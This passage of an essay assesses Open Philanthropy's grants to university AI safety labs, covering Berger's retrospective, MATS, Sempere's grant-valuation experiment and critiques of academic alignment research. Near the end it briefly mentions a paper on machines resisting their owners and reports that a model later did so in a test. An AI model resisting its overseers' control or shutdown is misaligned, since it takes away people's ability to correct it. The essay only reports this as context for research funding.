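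The closest thing to a public judgement of the grants came eight years after the first ones. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to expand technical safety funding. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and "disappointment with the returns to our past technical AI safety spending". The grants to professors were a minority of that spending, and he didn't single them out.

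Berger thought his colleagues had drawn the wrong lesson from the disappointment. He argued that more capable models had made it possible to test predictions about dangerous behaviour directly, so the poor results of earlier years were a bad guide to what new research could achieve. This is a fair defence of later spending, but it also suggests that some of the early work could not be done properly with the systems that existed then. Karnofsky had similarly worried in 2016 about funding research too soon.

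Yet in the same article Berger called the early investments in field-building very prescient. In his 2026 letter, he wrote that Open Philanthropy had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" by paying for training and young research centres, and by letting grantees try different approaches. The statements are consistent if the early money produced useful people more reliably than useful findings, as Dewey had predicted.

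His main example, however, was the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) rather than a professor's lab. MATS trains people for careers in AI safety. It was a side project by people connected with a Stanford student initiative when it received its first $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. By 2026 it was running several cohorts a year, each with about 100 people, and reported that more than 80% of its former participants worked full-time in AI safety and security. That figure has the same weakness as the record of the professors' students, because many applicants already wanted such a career. But MATS trains people in months, while a doctorate takes years, so it is better suited than a university lab to the short timelines Dewey asked about.

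Cotra's 2023 announcement contains a less direct judgement. It lists questions that her team had still not answered seven years after the first grant. One was whether research in the tradition of assistance games, on which Russell's centre had built its reputation, could suggest useful experiments on language models. Another was how work on adversarial attacks and defences, which the robustness grants had funded, would eventually reduce the risk.

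### An outside estimate

In 2022 the forecaster Nuño Sempere asked six researchers to compare nine AI grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. He asked how much more valuable one grant was than another, counting only what would not have happened without each grant (*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*). Two of the nine were for professors' labs, $1,145,000 for Abbeel and Tamar and $100,000 for Boneh and Tramèr.

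The researchers first compared pairs of grants in an app. They then grouped the grants, compared each with a reference grant for its group, and valued the reference grants relative to one year of Paul Christiano's work. After an hour's discussion, they revised their estimates. Many of them put most of the value on a single grant, and they widely agreed that several others were close to worthless. Before the discussion, for example, one researcher gave 71% of the total value to Oxford's research on the politics of AI and 21% to the next grant.

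In his first comparisons, one participant rated the 2018 class of doctoral fellows as 100 to 1,000 times more valuable than the award to Abbeel and Tamar, which cost almost the same. He thought the fellows had produced more relevant research. He thought the grant to Boneh and Tramèr had led to nothing substantial, which is a harsh view given Tramèr's later attacks on published defences.

The numbers deserve little weight. The participants were Sempere's friends or colleagues, and each spent only two or three hours on all nine grants. The two methods often produced ranges that did not overlap, even for the same person and grant. The estimates came closer together after the discussion, but people who have just talked for an hour may agree for social reasons. Sempere recommended slower methods for important decisions. The experiment suggests that in 2022 informed outsiders saw very large differences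 between grants, so an average across the programme could hide the fact that only one of several grants mattered.

### Did rich labs need the money?

The oldest complaint about these grants is that the recipients could have paid for the research themselves, and there is good evidence for it. Bengio's institute asked for modest sums because it was already well funded, and nearly all the students who wrote Liang's main papers had fellowships. Several of the professors later joined or founded companies with far more money than any foundation gives a university lab.

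Open Philanthropy answered in 2017 that it was paying for professors' attention to AI safety as well as for research. A grant gives a professor with a rich lab a reason to choose this subject over others and to keep discussing it with the funder. The best evidence for this would be a professor who changed direction because of a grant, but the clearest change, Bengio's, came after his grant had ended, and he attributes it to ChatGPT. Steinhardt's 2025 award is easier to defend because it pays for computing, which university labs often lack. Experiments on large language models need a great deal of it, and companies can afford much more than universities can.

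Cost can also be a reason to fund professors. In 2023 some online critics of Redwood, which had by then received about $20 million from Open Philanthropy, argued that its best research was comparable to much less costly work by doctoral students and independent researchers. The critics had deliberately chosen some of the best academic examples, so their comparison is weak evidence of what an average grant to a professor buys.

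### Old work under a new name

Open Philanthropy had worried since 2017 that researchers would describe their existing work as safety research. The robustness grants are the most open to this criticism. Madry, Kolter and Wagner already studied attacks on machine learning, and Open Philanthropy described most of the awards in nearly the same words, calling the research "a means to improve AI safety" without explaining how.

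Money spent on relabelled work is not necessarily wasted. If robustness matters for advanced AI, it makes sense to pay the leading specialists to do more robustness research, whatever they call it. It is harder to tell whether they did more. Someone could compare the subjects of each professor's papers in the three years before and after a grant, using similar professors who received nothing as a control group. No such comparison of these grants seems to exist, so both sides mostly argue from examples.

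In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy instead set eligibility criteria for each subject and warned applicants that they might have to connect their proposals to specific dangers, such as an AI agent acquiring goals its developers did not intend. This makes relabelling harder but gives applicants less freedom than the first professors had. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list favoured subjects its evaluators knew well, so good ideas outside their experience could lose out.

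### The hardest problems

Other critics think universities are the wrong place to solve alignment. Academics advance by regularly publishing clear results, but research on controlling a system far more capable than people may go years without producing one. One critic argued online that Open Philanthropy was counting on alignment methods that could never work for superintelligent systems, and was paying academics to make progress on them.

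An independent researcher who replied to Cotra's job announcement explained the worry more fully. He argued that facts about the world are consistent with one another, so almost any training data pushes a capable system towards the same accurate picture of the world. He saw nothing similar that would push a system towards human values. Training can give it only rough substitutes for them, and those may fail once the system can act in ways that nobody tested. If he is right, experiments on today's models could go well and still be misleading. He thought applying for a job with Cotra would be pointless because he expected the funder's leaders to reject this view.

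Academics don't always avoid such questions. A Berkeley group published "The Off-Switch Game", a paper about machines that might resist their owners, years before any model did so in a test. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy also sought a theory of AI behaviour that would hold for systems much more capable than people, and said it was far from confident that any existing technique would work for them.

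But the same call set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence and for purely conceptual work on the risks. It steered applicants towards subjects where experiments were possible. The funder had reason to prefer work it could assess quickly, because it had 21 subjects to cover and few people to read the proposals. A professor who wanted to spend five years on the hardest version of the problem would have had to persuade a cautious funder as well as work against the university's incentives.
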